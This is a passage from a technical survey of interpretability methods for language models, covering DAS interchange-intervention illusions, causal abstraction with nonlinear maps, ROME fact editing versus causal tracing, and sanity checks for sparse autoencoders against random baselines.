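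Another objection concerns the test for illusions, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. Makelov and his co-authors illustrated their argument with a tiny network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. They consider the third coordinate to genuinely carry the signal and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 to be illusory. Patching along either direction works equally well. For example, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

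Wu and his co-authors conclude that the test wrongly rejects the genuine direction, (0, 0, 1), but their calculation contains an error. Removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. Patching along a direction requires a unit vector, and they left this one at its original length of about 0.45. When it is rescaled to unit length, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because what remains of it is also a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Their broader criticism of the test still holds, since it can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

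Makelov and his co-authors acknowledge that calling the MLP direction illusory assumes the MLP is a sensible unit of analysis. Rotating the tiny network's hidden layer can make the illusory direction take over the role of the third coordinate, but a comparable rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They defend treating the MLP as a separate unit by pointing out that MLPs and attention heads seem to do different jobs.

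Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is specific. The MLP direction does show how GPT-2 responds when a patch pushes its activations into an unusual state. But it is poor evidence that GPT-2 uses the MLP to convey name order on ordinary sentences, because without the patch the MLP's output hardly depends on name order. The experiment with random weights counts against the possibility that the MLP contains two name-order variables whose effects normally cancel, because the MLP in that experiment was untrained.

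### Why a part can do more than the whole

In both columns of the table, swapping one learned direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole state that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen and how much of it is due to training.

Let Δ be the difference between the activations on the two inputs, and let w be the gradient of the output, so that a small change Δ in the activation changes the output by w · Δ. Patching along a unit vector d adds (d · Δ)d to the activation, which changes the output by

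(w · d)(d · Δ)

The effects of patching each direction in a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign. The sum is exact if the output is a linear function of the activation and approximate otherwise.

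Take w = (3, 1) and Δ = (1, −1). Patching the first coordinate changes the output by 3 and patching the second changes it by −1, so patching both changes it by 2. Changing the input moves the state along (1, −1)/√2, and patching along that direction also changes the output by exactly 2, so the −1 is part of the variable's effect rather than unrelated interference.

The largest effect comes from the direction halfway between w and Δ. It is

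½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖) = ½(2 + √10 · √2) ≈ 3.24

The same formula applies to the two-coordinate counterexample, where w = (0, 1) and Δ = (1, 0). Patching the whole state has no effect in that example, but the formula gives a maximum of 0.5, the effect achieved by patching along (1, 1)/√2. The perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, contributes −0.5.

How close a learned direction gets to this maximum depends on the training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has a larger effect than switching the whole input would. Gradient descent can therefore favour directions whose effect the complement would counteract if the whole input were switched.

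Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the input. DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median ratio of the DAS effect to the whole-state effect was between 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model. They then changed only the objective, penalising the squared distance from the effect of switching the input. Starting from the same initial directions, DAS ended a median of 3.0% away from that effect.

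This is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess at the output. Another possible explanation is that the inputs differ in a second property that pushes the other way. In several grammar tasks, for example, one sentence has "senators" where the other has "minister", so the nouns differ in meaning as well as number. But the excess was about as large when Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that differed only in number.

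The same thing happens inside the network. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites tested, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer. Training DAS to match the full effect of switching the input doesn't solve the problem there, because a single site usually carries only part of that effect. When DAS was trained to match the site's own whole-state effect instead, its effect ended up close to that target.

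Attention accounts for much of the excess inside the network. A learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched site, even where the ordinary difference between the inputs wouldn't. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention at its unpatched values, 58% of the excess disappeared, but patching the whole state kept 90% of its effect.

### Rankings by effect size

These results change how to interpret scores on CausalGym, a benchmark that uses 29 grammatical tasks to rank methods for locating concepts. A method scores higher when its patches shift the output more. DAS scores best, and its median score is 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching at every published model size.

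Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's released code swaps two token positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After they corrected the code, probes and differences of means came close to whole-state patching on the other 19 tasks, but DAS still scored above it on every one. DAS is the only method in the benchmark that trains its directions to produce a large effect, so its lead is not good evidence that it locates concepts more precisely.

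CausalGym also subtracts each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels, much as Hewitt and Liang did for probes. By this measure, DAS was no more selective than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Patch the whole state at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence at that layer, and use whichever effect is larger as the reference.
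2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of the reference, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference shows no effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also suggest repeating the patch with attention held fixed. Their running example is a short positive film review, which they patch from a negative one to see whether the model's verdict moves from "great" towards "terrible". These are some of the effects in Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of the effect of switching the whole review:

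| Site | Learned direction | Whole state (reference) |
|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 |

Swapping the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 has only a tenth of the effect of switching the review, and holding attention fixed removes 89% of the learned direction's effect there. Without the reference, this would look like the main place where the model stores the sentiment, ahead of "sweet" at layer 2.

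The check only compares effect sizes, so the result doesn't show whether a direction is the right one. Patching the residual-stream direction for name order has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%), so it would fail despite good independent evidence for that direction. The illusory direction in the copying network would pass, because patching it has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

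Whole-state patching is also a suitable reference only if the two inputs differ only in the variable of interest. In RAVEL, another benchmark, a patch might have to change the language spoken in a city without changing the city's other attributes. Copying the whole state changes all the attributes, so a good direction should do better than whole-state patching there.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), for example, already makes comparisons of this kind, testing each DAS subspace against the whole state, everything outside the subspace, and five random subspaces of the same size. Testing on new examples is also useful, because DAS doesn't always generalise. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic. The learned swaps covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions but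 still didn't work reliably on new problems. However, success on new examples is not enough, since the MLP direction in GPT-2 also worked on new sentences.

### The assumption that variables lie along straight lines

DAS swaps coordinates after a rotation, so it can find only variables that occupy directions or linear subspaces. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, defines when a network implements an algorithm, and it allows any invertible map φ in place of the rotation. One applies φ to the activation, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and maps the result back with the inverse of φ.

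Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the same task, under fairly weak conditions. Passing the test then provides almost no evidence about which algorithm the network uses. The main conditions are that the activations at each layer still determine the input and that, for each possible output, some activation at that layer would produce it.

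The reason is roughly that φ can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Since the activation determines the input, φ can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it and put the result in the coordinate to be swapped. After the swap, the inverse of φ can map to an activation that produces the required answer. The nonlinear probes of Othello-GPT had a milder form of this problem, because they computed a disc's colour from two other variables.

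Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using small invertible neural networks, and scored them on held-out examples. In one experiment, they used Pythia, a family of open language models, on the task of choosing between two names. The algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, it came close to 100% only in a fully trained model. The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

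The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find one from limited data. In practice, the maps didn't fit every algorithm. For one that stores the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and his co-authors attribute to the maps being too small. Still, the perfect scores on random networks show that a successful swap under a flexible map is not evidence of what a network has learned.

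The result of a causal test is therefore meaningful only under the assumption about geometry. Geiger and colleagues define a network as implementing an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and they argue that the choice of class should depend on the purpose of the explanation. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map, although some needed more than one dimension. This is modest support for linear maps, because most of the studies they cite looked only for linear structure.

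*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) responds to Sutter's result by pointing out that its own DAS map is linear. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but the two-coordinate counterexample still does, because there a single direction was enough to activate an unused path. The paper also reports its DAS results only as a margin above baselines that include random subspaces. This helps, but random subspaces are a lenient comparison because they aren't trained to change the output. Training DAS on a layer with random weights would be a stricter test, and the MLP direction in GPT-2 would have failed it.

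## Editing a fact through a model's weights

Editing a model's weights changes its answer permanently, while swapping an activation changes it for a single run. Researchers have often taken a successful edit as evidence that the fact they changed, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, was stored in the weights they edited. This inference came from viewing MLP layers as lookup tables.

### Neurons as keys and values

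*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) calls a neuron's read vector a key and its write vector a value. The neuron's activation measures how well the input matches the key, and the layer adds up the values, each weighted by its neuron's activation. These terms only rename parts of the MLP formula, but the paper also makes the empirical conjecture that each key captures a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

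Researchers multiply the write vector w by the unembedding matrix U to score how strongly it favours each token in the vocabulary. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, found that single write vectors often promote concepts that people can recognise. They used this finding to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost 50%. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argued that the same units are almost as easy to interpret as the learned dictionaries that had largely replaced them.

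In the last layer, Uw is the neuron's effect on the scores, apart from the final rescaling. In an earlier layer, Uw leaves out how later layers respond. Suppose the row of U for "Paris" is (1, 0), the row for "Rome" is (0, 1), and an early neuron writes (0, 1). Multiplying by U suggests that the neuron promotes "Rome". But if a later neuron reads along (0, 1) and writes (2, −1), the two together add (2, 0), which promotes "Paris". Interpreting early write vectors with U therefore assumes that early layers write in roughly the same coordinates as the last one.

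Shone and Dunlap tested part of this assumption by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis across most layers. This is a good reason to compare write vectors from different layers, but it doesn't fully justify multiplying them by U. Shone and Dunlap read the vectors with the J-lens, which first applies a matrix J representing the average effect of later layers. If J were the same for every middle layer, those layers would share a basis, but multiplying a write vector w directly by U would still give the wrong words unless J left directions roughly unchanged.

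### Tracing a fact to a layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to locate facts using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They first ran the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Next, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". Then they repeated the noisy run with one activation restored to its normal value. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation carried information the model needed.

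In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and his colleagues also tested whether the MLPs were necessary. They restored the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring it in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. So the early states seem to matter because MLPs in later layers process them further.

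From this they proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### Rank-one editing

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the MLP's output matrix W, whose columns are the write vectors, as a single memory. "Key" and "value" now have different meanings. The key k is the list of all the neurons' activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the layer's whole output, Wk. An edit has three steps:

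1. Find the key by averaging the activations over 50 short random texts that end with the subject.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output v that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else.
3. Change W so that k produces v.

The last step has an exact formula:

W′ = W + abᵀ, with b = C⁻¹k and a = (v − Wk)/(b · k)

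The matrix C records how strongly the neurons fire, separately and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. The new weights W′ map k to v, since W′k = Wk + (b · k)a = v. The update has rank one, meaning that for any neuron activations x, it adds (b · x)a, a multiple of the single vector a.

C limits the damage to other facts. Suppose k = (1, 1) and the second neuron's average squared activation is 4, compared with 1 for the first. If the neurons vary independently around zero, then b = (1, 0.25) and b · k = 1.25. An unrelated input that activates only the second neuron, x = (0, 1), receives 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the change intended for the subject. If b were equal to k, that input would receive 50%. The edit relies mostly on the first neuron because that neuron is less active on other text.

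Meng and his co-authors tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they wrote for the purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose old answer was still correct, that answer was the more probable one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the new answer more probable in 100% of cases on the original prompt, but it left the correct answer more probable in only 40.4% of cases for similar subjects. When the researchers used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, and it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer.

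Edits at layer 18, within the region that causal tracing had identified, generalised best to rephrased prompts. The team took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Whether tracing predicts the best layer

That comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing shows where a particular fact is stored, it should predict where editing that fact works best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that the model already stated correctly. For many of these facts, tracing located the fact in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing in layers 4–9 worked well.

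They applied ROME to each fact at nine layers. For each edit, they computed a rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, raising a probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a score of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers.

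They also measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures make tracing look worse than they should. The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, another dataset, GPT-2 XL and a different method of localisation.

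They also tried tasks that might depend more on where the original fact is stored, such as erasing it or making the model more confident in it. Across all their tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more to explain. The tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%. It helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is nearly the situation that tracing creates. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

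Tracing measures which activations carry information about the answer, which is a different problem from choosing which weights to edit. Hase and his co-authors don't conclude that tracing is useless, though. It correctly pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Some later work skips tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies editing methods to moral judgements and uses ROME at a software toolkit's default layer.

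Hase and his colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This explanation resembles Meng's conjecture about the middle layers, but they found it surprising. They cite evidence that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, whereas Meng and his co-authors had cited evidence that the order could change with little effect. The finding that neurons write in a nearly fixed basis makes the explanation more plausible. If a vector means roughly the same thing in layer 8 as in layer 15, later layers can respond to it similarly wherever an edit inserts it.

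### Editing a layer that never stored the fact

The algebra of ROME shows that a successful edit doesn't require a stored fact. Suppose a layer has two neurons and a single output, with weights W = (0, 1), and a subject's key is (1, 0). The layer's output for this subject is 0, so it contributes nothing to the answer. Changing W to (1, 1) makes the output 1. This rank-one edit works because the subject activates a neuron that previously had no effect. A rank-one update can make a layer map any given nonzero key to any chosen value. The edit succeeds if the key is distinctive enough and later layers turn the new value into the desired answer.

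Makelov and colleagues showed that this is closely related to their dormant-direction argument about patching. Let d be a unit vector in the space of neuron activations. Patching along d from activations x′ into x changes the MLP's output by

(d · x′ − d · x) Wd

while a rank-one edit changes it by (b · x)a. In both cases, the change is a multiple of one fixed vector.

For any patch between two examples, a rank-one edit can make exactly the same change to the MLP's output at the patched token. The edit also affects every other token, but Makelov and his co-authors found that this barely changed the model's predictions. Like the patch for name order, their patches for facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location depended on the part of the direction d that can't affect the MLP's output, and patching the MLP's entire activation did almost nothing. Equivalent edits therefore exist even in layers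 that seem to contribute little to the fact.

Turning an edit into a patch is harder, because the unit length of d limits the size of a patch. Makelov and his colleagues therefore allowed d to have any length and changed the activations from x to x − (d · x)d. To imitate a ROME edit, they built d from two parts. The first part makes Wd point along a. The second part has no effect on the output by itself, and they chose it to make d · x match the edit's b · x as closely as possible, up to a constant. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the result closely resembled the original ROME edit. When they removed the second part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

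This explains how ROME can work in layers where tracing finds little. Those layers may still contain something about the fact, because patching one layer could have a negligible effect if the model spreads the fact over many. Using a dormant direction is still a legitimate way to edit a model, since an edit is supposed to change it. According to Makelov and his co-authors, the illusion is inferring from the edit's success that the layer stored the fact.

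A successful edit shows that b picks out the subject well enough and that later layers can turn a into the new answer. But gradient descent optimized the value v for its effect, so the model may never write anything along a on its own. Calling a "the direction for being in Rome" would require evidence that the unedited model writes it for the Colosseum and other things in Rome.

Tests on related statements suggest that ROME changes a particular association and can leave the model's other knowledge about the subject as it was. Meng and his co-authors found that changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer takes a separate edit. Makelov and his co-authors also cite work by Cohen and colleagues in which edits often failed to change other facts that follow from the edited one.

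An edit can also leave a recognisable pattern in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of ROME's update can help identify the edited layer. An inserted fact is therefore weak evidence of how training stores facts, even when the edited model uses it fluently.

### Several paths to the same fact

Later evidence suggests that a fact usually has no single location. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that models recall facts through several paths. These paths can still be interpreted, because most of their neurons represent related concepts. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps of recall, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answers by steering those neurons. A step may be fairly local even when the whole fact isn't.

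When several paths in a model promote the same answer, adding a new answer can be much easier than removing the old one. Suppose three paths each raise the score of "Paris" by 2 and nothing promotes "Rome". Disabling one path leaves "Paris" ahead by 4. An edit that adds 8 to "Rome" puts it ahead by 2, which overrides the original fact without erasing it, since all three paths to "Paris" still work.

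Recall also depends on the state that later layers receive. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "key" to mean the residual stream at the subject's last token. Replacing a model's state at "Germany" with its own state at "France", for example, can change its answer about the capital from "Berlin" to "Paris". Across 20 pairs of models and 16 kinds of fact, swaps within one model produced the intended answer at a median rate of 55%. The median was 41% when the state came from a different model, after a rotation and a single rescaling. Controls, including random rotations, reached at most 2.2%.

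These experiments don't change the weights that complete the recall, so changing the state is often enough to change the fact a model recalls. But even a model's own states failed in almost half of the cases. Cheng and colleagues also used states from another model to recover 18% of what they call dark memories, facts that a model stores but fails to recall. They suggest that a poor key can make recall fail even when the knowledge is in the weights. This interpretation holds only if the imported state doesn't already contain the answer, because otherwise the fact would come from the other model.

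The difference between losing a fact and failing to recall it matters for unlearning, which aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on questions about that material, but most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

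## Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns tens of thousands of directions, and researchers work out afterwards what each one stands for, whereas to edit a fact they first choose the fact and then look for a vector that changes it. They usually conclude that the SAE's directions are features of the model because the SAE reconstructs the activations well from a few latents at a time and most latents have a description that predicts where they fire. Both results are good evidence only if an SAE would do worse when there was nothing learned to find. Researchers have tested this by training SAEs on untrained networks and by leaving part of the SAE untrained.

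### Image explanations that ignored the network

The precedent for random baselines comes from work on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classification, and researchers often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all by replacing a trained classifier's weights with random ones, block by block from the output down, and recomputing the maps. Maps based on plain gradients changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, stayed the same however much of the network was random.

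They also compared the maps with those from an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. The two looked very similar, and a reader could easily mistake an outline of a bird for an explanation of why a network recognised the bird.

With another method, integrated gradients, the bird also remained visible after several blocks had become random. But the maps had changed a great deal, because positive and negative pixels were scrambled. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method is unsuitable for a task if its output stays the same after a change that matters for that task.

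### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- a model with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
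- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices left in place
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding of each token with a new random vector every time the token occurred

For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 randomly chosen latents. The same model then used each description in two tests. In fuzzing, it judged whether the marked tokens in a passage were ones that activate the latent. In detection, it judged whether a passage contained any such tokens. Both tests were scored by AUROC, where guessing would score 0.5.

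In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. The randomised versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control on measures of reconstruction. At the smallest model sizes, the randomised versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as size increased.

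The auto-interpretability score was also insensitive to how well the SAE reconstructed the activations. In the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with 2 latents per dimension and 4 active at a time reconstructed them much worse than the standard SAE, which had 64 per dimension and 32 active, but it scored about the same.

One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and computed the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy of these shares is

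H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if later latents track more abstract properties. In randomised models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. One latent from a randomised model fired on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov".

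The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The control's latents fired on many tokens in no pattern that a description could capture. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. This difference doesn't show up in an average score over all latents.

### What a random network preserves

A random transformer can produce readable latents because it still gives every token its own vector, which the residual stream carries to later layers. A latent for "trainers" therefore requires no learning by the network. More generally, if an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

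W(Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ) = Σⱼ aⱼ (W fⱼ)

A random transformation changes the directions but not the strengths aⱼ, so if few features were active before it, few are active afterwards. Text is sparse in this sense, since most words are absent from most sentences, and an SAE can still find that structure after the transformation.

The formula doesn't cover nonlinear layers, but random MLPs seemed to make their inputs sparser in small simulations by Heap and colleagues. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or create it.

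Two earlier studies, however, found differences between trained and random models. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights, many latents fired on single tokens such as "span" or "file", and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. Auto-interpretability scores differed between this model and the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

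Heap and his co-authors suggest that language differs from chess because rare words tend to go with rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. The amount of computation may also matter. No single move reveals such an attack, so a network has to work it out from the whole game, and random weights won't do that. Probes for Othello boards failed on a random network, probably for the same reason. A random network is therefore a harder baseline to beat when single tokens reveal a property than when the property takes several steps to compute.

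Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find more in trained models than in randomized ones. They don't rule out that SAEs do find more.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

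- In a frozen decoder, the directions that latents write stay at their random starting values, and the rest of the SAE learns.
- In a frozen encoder, the vectors that latents read with stay random. The SAE learns only the thresholds for firing and the directions to write.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, the writing directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

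The paper's summary reports that these baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These scores come from two different baselines, the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and causal editing and the frozen decoder for sparse probing.

The table gives the results for one type of SAE with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing picks the one latent that best indicates a concept, such as a positive review, and measures its accuracy; guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing swaps selected latents between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". Its score averages how well the swap changes the intended attribute (the country) and how well it leaves others (the language)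 unchanged.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, random with the activations' covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
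| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Whether a baseline is a fair null model depends on the metric. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn its encoder, so random decoder directions don't make these scores meaningless. An SAE with a frozen encoder is the better comparison, and it did much worse on interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The interpretability score can therefore be used to distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones.

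Sparse probing separates trained SAEs from random baselines less clearly. The frozen encoder scored 14 points above chance, compared with 22 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen encoder's score to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of random latents some will correlate with almost any concept.

The causal editing scores should be compared with 0.5, because an edit that did nothing would score about 0 for changing the country and about 1 for preserving the language. At the two other sites tested, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. One frozen SAE in Llama scored 0.485 even though it reproduced none of the variance. The scores at those sites are probably close because no SAE edited the facts well. Layer 12 is more informative, and there the soft-frozen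 decoder did as well as the fully trained SAE.

"Match" also overstates the results as a whole. In 30 comparisons with three training runs each, the fully trained SAE did significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Three runs are too few to establish that the baseline equaled it in the others.

### How random a soft-frozen direction is

The soft-frozen decoder has the most impressive scores, but Korznikov and his co-authors argue that it can hardly learn feature directions. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the probability that any of the 73,728 random starting directions has a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. From this they infer that the good scores come from "vanishingly small adjustments" to random vectors.

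The calculation is right, but it sets the bar for having learned a feature very high. Let r be a latent's random start and t a feature direction perpendicular to it. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine with t is 0.6. Random cosines in 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.6 is almost 29 standard deviations above what chance would give. When this latent fires at strength 5, it writes 3 units of the feature along with 4 units of a random vector, which other latents can partly cancel. The latent has turned by 37 degrees, which is hardly a vanishingly small adjustment.

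Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits, which partly answers this objection. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction can turn by only 18 degrees and reach a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Probing and editing scores fell only a little. But 0.31 is still 15 standard deviations above chance. Uniformly random directions that couldn't move at all did much worse, with explained variance of 0.43 instead of 0.69 and an editing score of 0.56 instead of 0.68, so the small learned part of each direction seems to account for much of the performance.

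The soft-frozen decoder result shows that an SAE can score well even when none of its writing directions points closely along a feature. This weakens the case for reading dᵢ as the model's own direction. However, the result doesn't show that an SAE without learned directions scores just as well. Korznikov et al. describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Noise in the benchmarks

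Even where a trained SAE beats a random one, the score may be too noisy or too indirect to compare two trained SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests in SAEBench, the standard suite. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE to find how large a difference between two single runs must be before it can be trusted. The threshold was 0.016 for auto-interpretability and 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent. The probing gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is below that threshold, so it could be noise. Korznikov and colleagues, who averaged three training runs, didn't find it significant either.

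Two of the tests had worse problems. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most relevant to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe for that class loses more accuracy than probes for other classes. Spurious correlation removal trains a biased probe, for example on data in which all doctors are men, and checks whether removing the latents for gender reduces the bias. With 500 latents removed, both scores got worse as the SAE trained.

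Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features. An ideal SAE, with the true directions and strengths, scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal at the usual setting. Sparse probing did much better and mostly ranked SAEs by how closely their directions matched the true ones. But it failed to separate good SAEs from very good ones. Nearly all of them exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, although their match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

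The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Most metrics couldn't reliably rank SAEs that differed in a single setting. On several metrics, a different SAE ranked first for each of three training seeds.

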